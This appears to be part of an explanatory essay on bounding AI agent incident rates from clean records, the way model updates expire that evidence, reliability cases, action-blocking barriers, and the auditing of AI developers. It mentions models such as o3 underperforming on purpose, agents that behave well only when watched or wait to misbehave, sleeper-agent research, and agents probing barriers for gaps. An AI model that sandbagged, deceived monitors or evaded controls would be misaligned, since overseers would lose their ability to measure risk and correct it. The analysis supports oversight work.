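In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company tests five self-driving vehicles at a restricted site for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, enough for five vehicles to run for ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months will last only about ten months, although each month without a mishap extends that time. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, it always has at least 15 months left. The company can therefore control its risk by adjusting how fast the fleet grows.

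How far a clean record stretches depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Starting confidence that no dangerous fault exists | Further operation supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7% | 4% of past operation |
| 50% | 20% of past operation |
| 82% | As much again |
| 92% | 5 times past operation |
| 95% | 100 times past operation |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because someone who is already 95% sure that a system will never cause a mishap hardly needs the record. A single mishap also refutes the argument, because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault.

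Hardly anyone would claim that a large AI model has no dangerous faults. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting instead from confidence that the failure rate is extremely low. This gives nearly the same results as assuming confidence in the absence of faults, as long as the planned operation is too short for such a rate to matter. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that an agent causes at most one severe incident in 10 million tasks, and wants 90% confidence that each new stage of use will pass without one. At each stage, the developer could then allow three times as many tasks as the agent has already completed without a severe incident. After 1,000 such tasks, it could allow another 3,000, then 12,000, then 48,000. The approximation breaks down well before a million tasks, over which even an agent that just met the one-in-10-million standard would have about a 10%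 chance of a severe incident.

This is a sensible way to limit early risk, but it assumes that someone notices every mishap and that the mix of situations stays the same as use widens. An agent that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would pass every step. The method also leaves open where the 80% should come from. For cars, Bishop and colleagues mention laboratory tests, simulated driving and results from similar systems. An AI developer would need comparable evidence before the first task.

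### When the version changes

A new version has not yet completed any tasks, so strictly speaking, the bound of 4.3 incidents per million tasks does not apply to it. An assessor who was 95% sure of the old bound and is 90% sure that the new version is no worse can count on only 85% confidence that the bound holds for the new version.

Frequent updates make this a permanent problem. Suppose a developer releases six versions in a year and each completes a million tasks without a recorded severe incident. If one version had done all six million, the upper bound on its severe incident rate would be about 0.7 per million. With the tasks split across six versions, the bound for each is 4.3 per million. The pooled bound of 0.7 applies to the average of the six rates, so it provides some evidence about the developer's methods. But five versions could have been almost perfect and the sixth much worse,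 and the pooled bound doesn't apply to a seventh version.

An update can also change the detection probability. If the new model's failures are subtler and the monitor catches only 35% of them, a million tasks with no detected failures support an upper bound of 8.6 failures per million. The developer therefore has to repeat the test with planted failures after each update, preferably using ones the new model produced.

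Confidence bootstrapping has the same limitation. Bishop and colleagues note that it works only between upgrades, unless the company can convincingly show that an upgrade didn't make the system less safe.

Pan and colleagues build this problem into what they call a reliability case, a written argument that a system is dependable for a particular use. Each case specifies what would make its evidence expire. The middle column below summarizes their case for the California test cars discussed earlier, and the last column applies the same headings to the invented agent:

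| Element | California test cars | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Driving on public roads under the state's testing rules | Repairing programs for a company's staff |
| Operating conditions | California roads, December 2017 to November 2019 | Internal programs only, with no access to customer data |
| Failure | The car leaves autonomous mode | The agent changes or deletes something without permission |
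| Measure | Failures per mile, and their monthly trend | Severe incidents per million tasks, with a 95% bound |
| Evidence | Reports that the state required | One million logged tasks and 100 planted failures |
| Monitoring | Monthly rate | Monthly rate, with new planted failures |
| Limits and expiry | Ignores differences between vehicles and doesn't cover crashes | Expires when the model, instructions, tools or permissions change |

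Pan and colleagues propose that engineers write the case before they give a system more autonomy. The engineers would then record each change and retest whatever it affects, so they need not discard all their evidence after a small update. This is reasonable for a new tool that only a few tasks use, but much harder to apply to a retrained model, since any of its behavior may have changed.

The same rule would apply to AI systems that improve themselves. Pan and colleagues want developers to treat each change a system makes to itself as a repair. Developers would give each change a version number, test it independently and compare failures before and after. A person would have to confirm any change with serious consequences. If a system updated itself every day, though, each version would have only a day's record.

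### Evidence from outside the record

The starting confidence has to come from evidence other than the absence of incidents. Tests of dangerous abilities can provide some of this evidence, because they can show how much harm a failure could cause before one happens. If a model can't break into a well-defended network even with expert help, the developer can worry less about that kind of incident. But the testers have to make sure the model is really trying, since models such as o3 have sometimes underperformed on purpose.

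Studying a model's internal activity could help with the problem that no clean record can solve. In the earlier example, the odds that a system was safe, and not merely well behaved when watched, stayed at 12 to 1 however long the record grew. Suppose researchers had a check that raised an alarm for 80% of models that behave well only when watched and for 5% of safe ones. If a model passed the check, the odds would become

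12 × 0.95 / 0.20 = 57 to 1

Even an imperfect check would therefore provide evidence that a billion clean tasks could not. But nobody knows the real percentages. Researchers can measure them on models deliberately trained to hide something, as in *Sleeper Agents*, but a model that developed such behavior by itself might look quite different inside.

Developers can also limit what a model can do, so that safety depends less on its behavior. Pan and colleagues recommend that a separate program, which the agent can't switch off, check every action with outside effects against what the task permits. They would block irreversible actions until such controls have worked reliably in real use.

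A barrier like this is easier to test than the agent's intentions. If testers attempt 300 forbidden actions and the barrier stops them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. At that rate, the barrier would let through about four of the 430 severe incidents in the earlier example. But scripted attempts are easier to stop than an agent that keeps looking for a gap, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so the tests should include capable agents trying to get through.

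### Who checks the developer?

Developers hold most of this evidence and have an obvious interest in a good result. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House that promised independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord was "morally binding". On December 3, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates.

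By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. One aim of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

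Even some auditors are unhappy with the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers come from firms that sell audits, so they would benefit from a requirement to hire firms like theirs. But their concern is reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

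A harder problem is that auditors have no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is disagreement even about what auditors should have access to. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need to talk to staff, since a million documents can be as useless as none. He also worries that auditors who share an office with the staff will befriend them and find it hard to criticize them.

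Amodei would let Anthropic remove confidential material from the published findings, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Chiodo thinks this concedes too much, because outsiders would have trouble checking why something was missing.

Models may also behave differently when they are being audited. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when nothing suggests it is being watched. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, objects that random samples of use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An audit needs both samples of real use and tests designed to find failures that haven't occurred yet.

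Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. She would rather have outside groups investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the conclusions and notice if an evaluator had been too lenient. Cotra works at METR, which does this kind of investigation, but her argument doesn't depend on who does it.

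Her objection is strong against an audit that declares a model safe, but weaker against an audit of the incident record, because many claims about the record are precise enough to check. An auditor could plant failures without warning the team that runs the monitor, or look for version changes partway through a supposedly continuous record. They could also recount exposure, leaving out tasks in which the incident was impossible. This work requires access and patience more than a mature science of AI risk, so the auditors that the six companies hire could start immediately.
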